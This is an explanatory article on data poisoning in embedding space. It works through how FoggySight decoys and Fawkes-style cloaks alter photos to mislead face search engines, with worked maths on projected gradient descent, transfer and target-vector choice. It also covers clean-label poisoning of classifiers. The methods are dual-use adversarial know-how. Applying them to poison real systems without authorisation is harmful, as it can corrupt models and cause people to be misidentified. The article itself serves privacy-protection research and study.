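# Data poisoning in embedding space: how attackers and protectors choose their targets

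## Embeddings, poisoning and what it means to choose a target

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data that a machine learning system trains on or searches through, to change how the system later behaves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, treats it as an attack in which someone manipulates the training data and thereby compromises the model's performance at test time, when it processes new inputs. But some people poison data to protect a face or a body of artwork from machine learning they never agreed to, and they are not attackers in the ordinary sense.

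A woman is about to post a photo of herself. Companies scrape photos like hers from social media, store each one with a link to its profile, and sell searches in which a customer submits a picture of a stranger and gets back the profiles with the most similar faces. Before posting, she can run software that changes the pixels slightly, so that her friends still recognise her but the company's neural network treats the photo as resembling somebody else. She has to choose who that is. If she picks a friend who wants to stay hidden, her photo becomes a decoy, and a search for the friend may return her own profile instead. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposes a scheme of this kind. If she picks a stranger in order to mislead the network about her own face, the altered photo is a cloak, as in the tool Fawkes. The change to the pixels may be equally small in both cases, but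 the choice of target determines whom it protects. Someone who poisons a spam filter or an image classifier also has to choose a target, which may be a class ("spam", "dog") or a point in embedding space.

### Embeddings and the distance between faces

A face recognition network takes in a photo x and outputs a list of numbers f(x), usually 128 or 512 of them. This list is the photo's embedding, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The individual numbers need not represent recognisable features such as eye colour. The useful information is in the distances between points, which should be small for photos of the same person and large for photos of different people.

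Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network for exactly this. They fed it photos in threes: an anchor a, a second photo p of the same person, and a photo n of somebody else. Training aims at

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector and m is a safety margin, which they set at 0.2. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 between the two photos of one person and 0.6 between the anchor and the stranger. The stranger is further away, but not by the full margin, so the triplet adds 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1 to the loss, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Had the stranger been at 0.9, the triplet would have added nothing. Training of this sort, which shapes distances directly, is metric learning. The space of embeddings, together with the distance, is a metric space.

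A metric space appeals to a search company because it can represent people who weren't in the network's training data. A network that sorts faces into a fixed list of names can only output names on that list. With a metric space, the company can add a new person by embedding one photo.

Evtimov and colleagues compare faces by a normalised squared distance. For two embeddings u and v it is

D(u, v) = ‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖²

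Dividing each vector by its own length places both on a sphere of radius 1, so that only their directions count. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, and their D is 0. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the normalised vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and D is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. In general D equals 2 − 2 cos θ, with θ the angle between the vectors: it is 2 at a right angle and reaches its maximum of 4 when they point in opposite directions. (A mathematician would object that a squared distance is not strictly a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Squaring leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged, however, and a search depends only on the order.)

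### Searching for neighbours and drawing boundaries

A face search service embeds every photo in its lookup set, the labelled photos it has scraped. When a customer submits a query photo q, the service embeds that too and returns the k photos with the smallest distance D from q, along with their profiles. This nearest-neighbour lookup rule involves no training itself. It consists of stored examples and a distance measure, so altering the examples counts as poisoning even though the network doesn't change.

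A decoy with embedding d outranks a clean photo with embedding c when

D(f(q), d) < D(f(q), c)

and that is the whole mechanism. A decoy far from the query does nothing. Nor is it enough for a decoy to land in roughly the right region, because the company may already hold clean photos of the person, and those compete for the same places. If the service returns ten photos, a single decoy can take at most one of the ten.

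A trained classifier, by contrast, uses the examples to fit a decision boundary and then predicts from the boundary alone. In the simplest case, a classifier for dogs and fish computes w·z + b for an embedding z and answers "dog" when the result is positive; training sets the weights w and the offset b. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker makes a picture that looks like a dog to any person, and so is labelled "dog", but whose embedding is close to that of one particular fish photo. This is called clean-label poisoning because the label looks correct. Training rotates the boundary to put the picture on the dog side, and the nearby fish photo may end up there too. Since that photo is not in the training set, the loss does not penalise misclassifying it.

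Closeness helps in both systems, but for different reasons. In lookup, the distance from the poison to the query determines whether the attack works. In a classifier, distance matters only through its effect on the boundary. A poison very near the fish can still fail if the boundary passes between them, and a group of poisons further away can succeed if together they turn the boundary the right way. If the developer retrains the whole network rather than just the last layer, the embeddings move during training, so the target may no longer be where the attacker aimed.

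Ideally, an attacker would optimize the classifier's output directly, without working through the geometry of the embedding space. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formulate this as two nested problems in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* The outer problem is to choose poisoned examples that make the trained model assign one test input to the attacker's chosen class. The inner problem is to train that model on the clean and poisoned examples together. Because the poisoned examples affect the outer goal only through training, evaluating a candidate exactly would require training a model on it. Attackers therefore simplify the problem, often by holding the embedding network fixed, so that they choose a vector to aim for in embedding space instead of a class.

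The amount of poison also matters. The poison share is the fraction of the training data that the poisoner controls, so 500 altered images in a training set of 50,000 make a share of 1%. For face lookup, a more helpful number is the ratio of decoys to clean photos of the person they are meant to hide, because the poison share also counts millions of photos of other people that are too far from the query to be returned as matches.

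### Moving a photo to a chosen point

Let v be the target vector, the point toward which the photo should move. The software looks for a change δ to the pixels that solves

minimise D(f(x + δ), v), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition says that no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation bound. With ε = 4 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Other methods, that of Shafahi and colleagues among them, replace the hard limit with a penalty that grows with the change. (Xu and colleagues write the poison share as ε. Here ε is always the perturbation bound.)

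Earlier methods had aimed only at a wrong label. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues set out to make one image's internal vectors resemble another's. The method in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) accepts any vector as the target, whether or not an actual image produces it. This is useful because a protector may want to aim at the average of someone's embeddings, which usually doesn't correspond to any photo.

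The standard procedure is projected gradient descent. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats one update:

δ ← P( δ − α · sign(∇D(f(x + δ), v)) )

The gradient ∇D gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the distance to v. The procedure uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the opposite direction. It then applies the projection P, which returns any pixel outside the bound to the nearest permitted value. In the example above, with a step of 1, a pixel that keeps brightening reaches 124 after four steps, and the projection undoes the fifth. The procedure changes only the photo, not the network's weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) conjectures that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find significantly better solutions than this procedure does.

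Even so, the photo's embedding usually doesn't reach v, and Evtimov and colleagues expect this gap in their own scheme. The bound is often the cause, because it limits which embeddings the photo can reach, and v may not be among them. Raising ε makes more embeddings reachable, so the smallest attainable distance to v shrinks or stays the same, but the alteration becomes easier to see. The procedure can also miss the best permitted change, because the distance has many local optima as a function of the pixels and the gradient only gives the slope at the current point. Restarting from several random points helps somewhat.

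*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more mechanical failure. If the best point lies just outside the bound, a step of fixed size carries δ along the edge past the nearest permitted point, the next gradient sends it back, and δ alternates between two positions on the edge. Each update depends only on the current position, so once δ returns to an earlier position, it repeats the same loop until the procedure stops. The paper is about attacks on classifiers, but the update rule is the same apart from the objective. Choosing v alone therefore does not determine where the poisoner's photo ends up. In a face search, it can matter a good deal whether a decoy stops closer to the query than the clean photos or farther away.

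### When the network is a different one

All of this assumes that the protector has the company's network and can compute gradients on it. Often she has only a stand-in, and an alteration computed on the stand-in has to work on the company's network too. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) traces this kind of success, called transfer, to three properties. A linear approximation explains two of them. Let g be the gradient of the distance on the company's network and ĝ the gradient on the stand-in, and let the protector take a small step of length s against ĝ. The distance on the company's network then falls by about s · ‖g‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, cos θ is near zero and the distance hardly changes. If the company's network responds only weakly to small changes, ‖g‖ is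 small and the distance falls little even when the directions agree. The third property is how irregular the stand-in's own loss is. On a jagged surface the procedure can settle into a local minimum that other networks don't share, which is why Demontis and colleagues recommend simpler stand-ins.

Two networks trained separately will generally place the same face at different coordinates, so a target vector computed on the stand-in is meaningless as a position in the company's space. Schroff and colleagues could compare vectors from an old network and a new one only after special training with triplets that mixed embeddings from both. At most, a photo that lies near the friend's photos in one space may also lie near them in the other. To make this more likely, Evtimov and colleagues randomly crop, brighten and add noise to the photo during the procedure, and minimise the distance on several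 networks at once. They hope that an alteration that still works under these conditions relies on features that other networks share.

### What the poisoner is after

Poisoners pursue three aims. An attacker may want to change one prediction, such as the class of a single fish photo, and leave every other prediction intact so that nobody notices. A protector may want to hide one person or one artist's style. This is harder because she does not know which photo a customer will submit and has to cover a whole region of the embedding space, but easier because almost any wrong answer will do. The owner of a data set may want to spoil all of it, so that a model trained on it performs badly on most inputs. Demontis and colleagues call the attack on a few predictions an integrity attack and the general spoiling an availability attack. Hiding a person fits neither category well, because it affects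 only that person but has to work for many possible inputs.

Poisoning differs from evasion, which is the altering of an input at test time. Projected gradient descent can produce the altered photo in either case, but in evasion the photo is the query, whereas in poisoning it joins the data that the system will use to judge later queries. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can send its own messages to people whose mail the filter learns from. Similarly, someone in front of a street camera has no control over the query photo but some control over what she uploads. Backdoor poisoning combines the two methods, because the attacker poisons the training data and must also add a trigger pattern to the test input. NIST, the US standards institute, gives it a separate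 heading in a 2023 taxonomy.

### The word "target"

In the literature, "target" can mean the input under attack, the class the attacker wants, or the point toward which an altered input moves, among other things.

| Source | Phrase | Meaning | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | target instance | the test input whose prediction the attacker wants to change | victim input |
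| Shafahi and colleagues | target class | the correct class of that input | true class |
| Xu and colleagues | target label, poison class | the class that the attacker wants in its place | wrong class |
| Evtimov and colleagues | target vector | the point toward which an altered photo moves | target vector |
| Evtimov and colleagues | the target (in places) | the person whom the search is meant to find | protected person |
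| Demontis and colleagues | target model | the network that the attack must finally work on | the network under attack |

The second and third rows contradict each other. When an attacker wants a classifier to call a fish a dog, Shafahi and colleagues call "fish" the target class, while Xu and colleagues call "dog" the target label. From here on, "target" has neither meaning and appears in the terms "target vector" and "target identity". A target identity is the other person whose embeddings supply the target vectors when someone cloaks her own photos.

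## FoggySight: four ways to place decoys around a face

Suppose the friend who wants to stay hidden has used social media for ten years. A face search company has already copied her photos, with links to her profile, and she can't get them back. She can still alter every photo she posts from now on. Evtimov and colleagues tested how well that would protect her, and the result explains why their scheme, FoggySight, depends on other people.

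### Why acting alone fails

In the solo test, each person moves the embeddings of her own photos as far as possible from where they started. She doesn't know which query photo someone will submit, but it will probably resemble her ordinary photos, so she uses the original embedding of each photo as a stand-in for the query. For a photo x, the software solves

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

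This is projected gradient ascent. It needs no target vector because any direction away from the starting point will do. At δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and the procedure would never move. Evtimov and colleagues therefore start it from a small amount of random noise.

FoggySight scores the outcome in two ways. Recall at k is the share of the k results that show the person in the query photo (most people who work on search engines would call this precision). Discovery at k is the share of searches in which at least one of the k results shows that person. If three of ten results do, recall for that search is 30%, and the search counts as a discovery. Recall is more useful when the searcher glances at the results and goes with the majority, while discovery is more useful when the searcher has time to investigate every profile.

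When people altered all of their photos, a perturbation bound of 0.04 was enough to cut recall to almost 0 and discovery at k = 100 to about 10%. The bound is measured in standard deviations of the pixel values, so if a photo's brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, no pixel changes by more than 2 levels. Someone who controls all of her photos can apparently hide quite well by herself, at least from a network whose gradients she can compute.

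The friend doesn't have complete control over her photos. When Evtimov and colleagues let people alter only 75% of theirs, discovery rose drastically, because the lookup compares the query with each stored photo separately. Say the company holds 40 photos of the friend and she managed to alter 30 of them. The ten clean ones are exactly as close to a query as they were before. The 30 altered ones are now too far away to displace them, so a search for ten results can still return all ten clean photos. Altering a photo this way protects her no more than never posting it. To push the clean photos down the list, photos under other people's names have to land nearer to the query.

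### The threat model

FoggySight is meant for people in the friend's position. Evtimov and colleagues assume that the company holds a core of clean photos that nobody can alter or withdraw. Untagging or deleting photos now does little, because the company has already stored the link between the face and the profile. This assumption has become safer since then. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition by the group behind Fawkes, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) reported that the search company Clearview AI had over 3 billion images. Clearview AI (2026) now claims more than 70 billion, from sources including news media, mugshot websites and public social media.

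They also assume that nobody controls the query photo. It may come from a street camera, a webcam or a website that the company doesn't scrape. Other researchers have designed glasses and hats with printed patterns that cause recognition errors, but Wenger and colleagues point out that a person would have to wear them wherever there might be a camera.

Evtimov and colleagues assume that the protectors have access to the company's network and can compute gradients on it. They defend this by noting that models leak even from secure organisations, that a regulator might force the company to publish its model, and that the company may be using a public network. Wenger and colleagues report that many operators, including large firms and government agencies, buy or license a network instead of building their own, but a licensed network isn't a public one. Where protectors lack access, they have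 to rely on transfer.

The most doubtful assumption is that, once the scheme is running, the company will pick up only altered photos of the people who take part. Other people post photos of the friend too, and Wenger and colleagues describe operators that add query photos to the lookup set after identifying them. US border authorities, for instance, add the photos they take of foreign travellers to a larger government database. Every new clean photo raises the number of decoys the friend needs. If she has 50 clean photos and 200 decoys, the ratio is 4 to 1. Ten more clean photos reduce it to 3.3 to 1, and her protectors have to upload another 40 decoys to restore it.

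Protectors post their decoys publicly on their own profiles, and the company scrapes them along with everything else. Every decoy carries the correct name, since it shows the person whose profile it is on.

Ideally, a search for the friend returns none of her own photos. If some do appear, Evtimov and colleagues want them mixed with photos of so many other people that the searcher can't tell who is in the query. They present this as plausible deniability and say it isn't enough for someone who must not be found.

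### Four rules for choosing the target vector

The best target vector would be the embedding of the query photo, but the protector doesn't know it. She has to guess where queries will land or spread the decoys widely enough that where they land doesn't matter. Evtimov and colleagues consider four rules for choosing targets.

The protectors could all aim their decoys at the same photo of the friend. Once someone has picked the photo, they need no further coordination. They also learn very little about her, which matters because earlier researchers have reconstructed a person's appearance from a facial embedding. But the rule only works if queries land near that photo. If it is a typical picture of her, the decoys will rank ahead of many of her other photos. If it is unusual, such as one of her laughing in profile at a wedding, most queries will land closer to her remaining clean photos than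 to any decoy.

Alternatively, each protector could aim at a randomly chosen one of the friend's lookup photos. Protectors then wouldn't have to guess where queries will land, because the clean photo nearest to any query has decoys of its own. If the software always reached its target vector exactly, placing nine decoys at every clean photo's vector would make a search for ten results return nine decoys and one true photo. The friend's 50 clean photos would require 450 decoys, and that number would grow in proportion to the number of clean photos.

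In practice the software misses its target, and a decoy helps only if the miss is toward the query. The protectors can't control this, because they don't know where the query will be and can't easily predict the direction of the miss. So they may need more decoys than the proportional rule suggests.

The random draw also takes more coordination than it seems to. Evtimov and colleagues worry that protectors will choose a favourite photo instead of drawing at random, since any bias leaves some photos with too few decoys. But random draws also leave gaps. If 100 protectors each draw one of 50 photos, the average photo gets two decoys, but the chance that a given photo gets none is (49/50)¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so six or seven photos would be left uncovered. A coordinator who hands out the photos in turn can avoid this. As for privacy, the protectors together see nearly every photo of the friend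 in the lookup set, or at least its embedding. Those photos were public when the company scraped them, but she may have taken them down since.

The protectors could instead average the embeddings of all her lookup photos and aim at the mean. If query and lookup photos come from the same distribution, and that distribution is close enough to normal, the most likely place for a query is the mean. If the distribution is also narrow, few queries will land far from the mean, so a dense cluster of decoys there should outrank most of the clean photos. The friend also needs enough lookup photos for their average to be a good estimate of the distribution's mean.

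The mean has another advantage, which doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Scale each of the friend's embeddings to length 1 and let r be the length of their average. If all her photos had the same embedding, r would be 1, and the more they scatter the smaller it gets. For a query drawn independently from the same distribution, the average of D is

2 − 2r to the mean, and 2 − 2r² to a clean photo chosen at random.

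The difference arises because the clean photo and the query each deviate from the mean, and both deviations separate them, while only the query's deviation separates it from the mean. With r = 0.8, the average is 0.4 for the mean and 0.72 for a clean photo. A decoy placed at the mean is therefore much closer to the typical query than the typical clean photo is, and it would still be closer if it missed the mean by some distance. But the search depends on the nearest clean photo, which may be far closer than the mean if the friend once posted a picture taken from the same angle and in the same light as the query.

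Coordination is easy because one person can compute the mean and give it to everyone. Evtimov and colleagues add that this reveals less to the protectors than the random draw does. But the mean lies in the middle of the friend's photos, so anyone who has it and the same network could still use it to recognise her.

The last rule is meant for queries that scatter more widely than lookup photos. That seems likely enough, because people choose the photos they post, whereas a query may be a blurred frame from a ceiling camera. Evtimov and colleagues suppose that such queries have the same mean as the lookup photos but a higher variance, so they want some decoys to land away from the centre. They fit a normal (Gaussian) distribution to the friend's embeddings, and each protector draws a target vector from it. The protectors need to share only the mean and variance, or a coordinator can draw the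 vectors and give each protector a single vector, which corresponds to no actual photo.

The fit doesn't quite match the reasoning behind it. The variance comes from the lookup photos, so if queries really do scatter more widely, the decoys will still be too tightly packed. Wider scatter also doesn't make a random draw closer to the queries, on average, than the mean is. Without the scaling to length 1, let W be the variance of the queries and V that of the lookup photos, each summed over all dimensions. The average squared distance from a query is W to the mean and W + V to a draw. Random draws can still help if one decoy happens to land right beside the query, closer than any clean photo. That chance may be worth having in two dimensions, but in 128 or 512 dimensions a decoy can miss in far more directions, so the chance is much smaller.

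### Six decoys on a circle

An invented example in two dimensions shows how the rules differ. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a circle, so an angle describes each one. The friend has three clean photos, at −20, 0 and 20 degrees, and the query is at 15 degrees. Her protectors have six decoys, and each misses its target vector by 3 degrees, three to one side and three to the other. No stranger's photo lies within 40 degrees of the query. Since D grows with the angle between two embeddings, the search returns photos in order of their angle from the query.

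If the protectors aim at the mean, which is at 0 degrees, three decoys land at 3 degrees and three at −3. The clean photo at 20 degrees is nearest to the query, 5 degrees away. The three decoys at 3 degrees come next, 12 degrees away, followed by the clean photo at 0, the three decoys at −3, and the clean photo at −20.

If they aim two decoys at each clean photo instead, the decoys land at −23, −17, −3, 3, 17 and 23. The decoy at 17 is now nearest to the query, 2 degrees away, and the clean photo at 20 drops to second place. The decoys around −20 are too far from the query to help much. The one at −23 is even farther away than the clean photo it was meant to hide, which ranks eighth.

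The table shows how many of the results are true photos. It also includes the rule in which all protectors aim at one shared photo, with both a lucky and an unlucky choice of that photo.

| Where the six decoys aim | 1 result | 5 results | 8 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The mean, at 0 degrees | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two at each clean photo | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All at the photo at 20 degrees | 0 | 1 | 2 |
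| All at the photo at −20 degrees | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The better rule for the protectors depends on how many results the searcher reads. If the searcher reads only the top result, two decoys per photo work better than the mean, because the mean leaves the friend at the top of the list. The two rules tie at five results. At eight, the mean is better because it leaves 2 true photos in the results, while two decoys per photo leave 3.

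The best placement also depends on where the query lands. If it had landed at 2 degrees, near the centre, aiming at the mean would have done at least as well as placing two decoys per photo, for any number of results. Aiming every decoy at the photo at 20 degrees does best in the table only because the query landed beside that photo. With a query at −15 degrees, the last two rows would trade places.

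Drawing target vectors from the fitted normal distribution gives a different result each time. The three clean photos have a standard deviation of about 16 degrees. If the protectors draw from a normal distribution of that width, on average about one of the six decoys falls within 5 degrees of the query. The chance that at least one does, and so replaces the clean photo at 20 degrees as the top match, is roughly 65%, compared with zero when the mean is the target vector.

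Protectors can't choose how many results a search returns, and they may not even know the number. Microsoft's Azure Face service, which Evtimov and colleagues used in some of their experiments, returned only the best match. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, Clearview explained in 2022 that its search returned matching images and links and left it to the investigator to follow them. Following links takes time, which in effect limits how far down the list an investigator goes. The same article describes an internal Clearview prototype, InquiryIQ, that would take over much of this work by browsing the web and compiling possible identities after a search. Clearview says it has never given the tool to customers and has no plans to release it in its current form. If such tools come into use, searchers will be able to follow up many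 more results, and being in eighth place instead of first will help the friend less.

### Who assigns the decoys

The friend could work alone, opening fake accounts and filling them with decoys. Unlike in the solo test, these decoys would carry other names and land near her clean photos. Evtimov and colleagues doubt that one person could produce enough decoys without breaking the websites' rules.

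A social media company could do it for her. It already holds its users' photos and could alter new uploads automatically, either for everyone or for those who opt in. Users wouldn't have to trust one another or agree on anything, and the company could switch to a different rule if the first one worked badly. Wenger and colleagues also think platforms are better placed than individuals to do this sort of work, partly because a platform can alter photos of the friend that other people have posted.

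However, a platform controls only its own uploads. The search company puts photos from every source into one lookup set, so the platform's decoys also compete with clean photos from elsewhere. The platform can't tell how many of those there are, so it can't know how many decoys would be enough. If it computes the mean from the friend's holiday pictures, but the search company also has her staff portrait and some press photos, it may aim its decoys at the wrong point.

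Finally, users could organise themselves through a browser extension or phone app that turns their uploads into decoys. They could cover several websites at once, and they wouldn't need the friend's consent because they could collect her public photos themselves. But some will run outdated software, some will stop taking part, and a few may deliberately aim their decoys somewhere else.

Another problem arises when protected people are also protectors. Suppose the friend's recent photos are decoys for Tom. A protector who tries to hide her by aiming at one of those photos will place the new decoy near Tom's embeddings instead of hers, which gives Tom more protection than intended and her less.

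Evtimov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this. In the first round, the protectors aimed at randomly chosen clean photos. In the second, every target vector was the embedding of a decoy from the first round. The protection did not get worse. They attribute this to the errors balancing out, because each person lost decoys to somebody else and gained about as many that were meant for others. This depended on a closed group in which everyone was both a protector and a protected person. If the friend uploads decoys for others while some of them only receive protection, she may not get back as many decoys as she gives, so Evtimov and colleagues recommend that every participant do both.

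### When the search names a protector

Protectors risk being mistaken for the person they protect. If one protector supplies all the decoys for a friend and the scheme works, a search for the friend repeatedly returns the protector. The searcher will reasonably conclude that the protector is the person in the query photo, and may do to her whatever he intended for the friend. If many protectors supply decoys, each appears only once or twice and no name stands out. The one rule Evtimov and colleagues set for matching protectors with protected people is therefore that no protector should supply too many of a person's decoys relative to the others.

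A group can easily satisfy this rule. If 20 people each have 19 photos to upload, each of them can aim one photo at every other member, so everyone receives 19 decoys from 19 different protectors. Two friends who protect only each other break the rule, because a search for either one will point to the other. Users who organise themselves may form such arrangements without noticing, which is one reason why Evtimov and colleagues suggest central coordination.

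The measure they use for this risk doesn't fully capture it. They call it identity uniformity, and for a search with k results it equals

1 − (number of different people in the results) / (number of different people in the lookup set)

Lower values are better for the friend, but the score depends on how many people appear in the results, not on how many photos each person has. If a search returned 50 photos of ten protectors, with five of each, the searcher would have ten equally good candidates. If 41 of the photos showed one protector and the other nine people appeared once each, the score would be the same, although the searcher would have an obvious suspect. It would be more useful to measure the largest share of the results that belongs to any one protector.

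The harm from being named depends on what the searcher does next. US Customs and Border Protection arranged to buy 15 Clearview licences in 2026. It has said that it investigates every potential identification and takes no enforcement action based solely on the tool's leads, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. That should protect someone wrongly named from the worst outcome, though the investigation itself may be unpleasant. Evtimov and colleagues mention stalkers and criminal groups as possible searchers, and they have no such procedure.

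A searcher who compares ten returned faces with the query photo may be able to rule out most of the decoys, because a decoy still looks like the protector to a human. This is good for the protectors but bad for the friend if even one of her clean photos is on the list. None of the measures accounts for this. Protectors who look like the friend would be harder to rule out, but they would also be the most likely to be mistaken for her.

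A protector gets rather little in return for the risk. Each decoy she posts leaves one fewer clean photo of herself in the lookup set, which helps her about as much as the solo test suggests. The main benefit comes from the decoys that others upload for her, if they do. She has volunteered for the risk, but Wenger and colleagues raise the broader concern that a tool that makes a search return the wrong person may harm people who never chose to use it. That concern would apply to FoggySight if a platform turned every user's photos into decoys by default.

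## FoggySight: what the experiments found

Evtimov and colleagues tested four targets for decoys on the same set of faces: one shared photo of the protected person, randomly drawn clean photos of her, the mean of those photos, and draws from a normal distribution fitted to them. They recommend the mean, although the random photos did better in most of their measurements. Which target works better seems to depend on how many decoys there are and how far down the list the searcher reads.

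### The test and its three measures

The FoggySight experiments used 50 photos of each of 19 people, picked at random from the 500 in the test part of VGGFace2, a public collection of face photos. Altering every photo once toward each of the other 18 people produced 19 × 50 × 18 = 17,100 decoys, or 900 for each person. The lookup set was a sample of these decoys and the clean photos, and five more photos of each person served as queries. In the main tests, the protectors and the search company used the same network, an Inception-ResNet trained on other VGGFace2 photos.

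Recall at k and discovery at k are the measures from the solo test. Recall is the share of the k results that show the person in the query, and discovery is the share of searches that return her at all. At k = 1 they are equal. Discovery can't fall as the list gets longer, because a longer list contains the shorter one. Recall is limited on long lists, since someone with 50 clean photos can't fill more than half of 100 results even if nobody protects her.

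The third measure, identity uniformity, is 1 minus the share of people in the lookup set who appear in the results, so lower is better. It is informative only when a search returns many results. With 19 people in the set, a search that returns one result always scores 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95, and one that returns five can't score below 0.74. In the caption to the graph for the random photos, Evtimov and colleagues list "high identity uniformity" among the signs of success, but their definition and their discussion of the same graph treat values near 0 as success.

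### What each rule achieved

| Where the decoys aim | Recall at k = 1 | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| One shared photo | 80 to 90%, even at large perturbation bounds | generally above 90% on lists of more than one result |
| Randomly drawn clean photos | about 20% at bounds of 0.04 or more | about 20%, but 100% at k = 100 |
| The mean | 10 to 20 points higher than with random photos | worse than with random photos on short lists, better at k = 100 |
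| Draws from a fitted normal distribution | as with the mean, or worse | up to 10% higher than with the mean (k = 5, bound 0.06) |

Aiming all the decoys at one shared photo gives almost no protection. In a later test without decoys, the nearest photo showed the right person about 90% of the time, so this rule hardly changes the top result. A larger perturbation bound doesn't help much, because it only moves the decoys closer to a point that most queries are not near.

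Random photos do far better, except that a search for 100 results always finds the protected person. Evtimov and colleagues attribute this to the search returning so many results. A rough count suggests that better software wouldn't have changed it. Suppose all 900 decoys were in the lookup set and each landed exactly on its target vector. Each clean photo would then be grouped with 18 decoys on average. A list of 100 results would include about five of these groups, and so about five clean photos, making recall 5% and discovery 100%. To keep the protected person off such a list, the protectors would need about 100 decoys for each clean photo, or 5,000 in all.

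Evtimov and colleagues consider discovery too harsh a measure for long lists, and the same count partly supports this. The other 95 results would be photos of 18 protectors, about five each, so the protected person would appear no more often than anyone else. The identity uniformity they measured is close to 0 for such lists at bounds of 0.06 or more. A searcher who only counted names would learn nothing, but one who compared the faces with the query might still learn something.

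Aiming at the mean produces a different pattern because all the decoys are in roughly the same place. Clean photos that are closer to the query than the mean is come first on the list, and after them come hundreds of decoys in a row. If there are three such clean photos, a search for five results returns three photos of her, and so does a search for 100. Recall should therefore fall as the list gets longer, which is what Evtimov and colleagues observed. Discovery should barely rise, and this explains how the mean can do worse than random photos on short lists and still hide more people at k = 100. (They also write that recall with random photos grows with k. That is hard to square with the values they give, 20% for the top result and close to 0 for longer lists.)

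Drawing target vectors from the normal distribution should help when queries scatter more widely than lookup photos. In the experiment, both came from the same pool, so the extra scatter could only hurt. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that decoys aimed at the mean already spread out enough by missing it, and that drawing a random target vector adds a second error.

Random photos beat the mean on short lists, but random draws with about the same spread don't. This is probably because a decoy has to be closer to the query than the nearest clean photo to become the top result. The random-photo rule places decoys right next to that photo, whichever one it is, and about half of them need only a small miss in the query's direction to outrank it. A draw from the fitted distribution lands in the same general region but not beside any particular photo, so it rarely beats the nearest of 50 clean photos.

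Under every rule, a larger bound gave better protection, but the gains beyond 0.06 were marginal. For a photo whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, a bound of 0.06 allows a change of 3 levels. Even at the largest bounds, the decoys did not reach their target vectors, and Evtimov and colleagues call the remaining distance irreducible. Some of it may come from their settings, since they used a step size of 0.1 and stopped after ten rounds in a row without improvement. If the software followed only the sign of the gradient, as the standard procedure does, one step was larger than the 0.06 bound and would have moved a pixel almost from one edge of its permitted range to the other. A finer search might have brought the decoys closer to their targets.

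### Is the mean the best target?

In their introduction, Evtimov and colleagues call the mean "the most effective approach". In the results, they write that it is less effective than random photos at any bound and list length, except for discovery on long lists. They then choose it for their tests on unknown networks because, they say, it was the most successful method so far. They had already made the recommendation in their preprint. Evtimov repeats both judgements in his doctoral dissertation, *Disrupting Machine Learning* (2021), without reconciling them.

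Only one experiment supports using the mean as the target. With k = 50 and a bound of 0.06, Evtimov and colleagues varied the number of decoys and found that recall fell fastest when protectors aimed them at the mean. They propose using the mean with a larger bound, so that protectors can use fewer decoys and make up for the weaker protection by changing each photo more.

Both findings can be right. Let r be the number of decoys per clean photo and m the number of clean photos that are closer to the query than the mean is, and assume again that every decoy reaches its target vector. With random photos, one photo in every 1 + r near the query is clean, so a list of k results contains about k/(1 + r) photos of the protected person. With the mean it contains m, provided there are enough decoys to fill the rest of the list. The mean is therefore the better choice when

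m < k / (1 + r)

For an invented person with m = 10 and a list of 50 results, the number of true photos in the list is:

| Decoys per clean photo | Random photos | The mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 18 | 3 | 10 |

Placing decoys around the mean works clearly better when there are few of them, because every decoy is useful for every query, whereas most decoys around randomly chosen photos are too far away to matter. As decoys are added, the number of true photos keeps falling under the random rule but stays at m under the mean. A test with up to 18 decoys per clean photo would therefore favour random photos, while a test that begins with very few would favour the mean. The length of the list, k, also affects the comparison. At k = 1, the condition can't hold for any query that has at least one clean photo closer than the mean, however few decoys there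 are.

The formula overestimates the protection for the random photos because real decoys miss their targets. With 18 decoys for each clean photo, it predicts that the top result will show the protected person in about 5% of searches (1 in 19), but the experiment found 20%.

Protectors who have few decoys and expect the searcher to look through many faces should probably aim at the mean. Those who have many decoys, or who expect the searcher to look only at the first few faces, should use the random photos.

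### How many decoys are enough

Evtimov and colleagues say in their introduction that protectors who have the company's network need 2 to 4 decoys for each clean photo, but in their discussion they say it takes at least 5 to bring recall at k = 1 below 50%.

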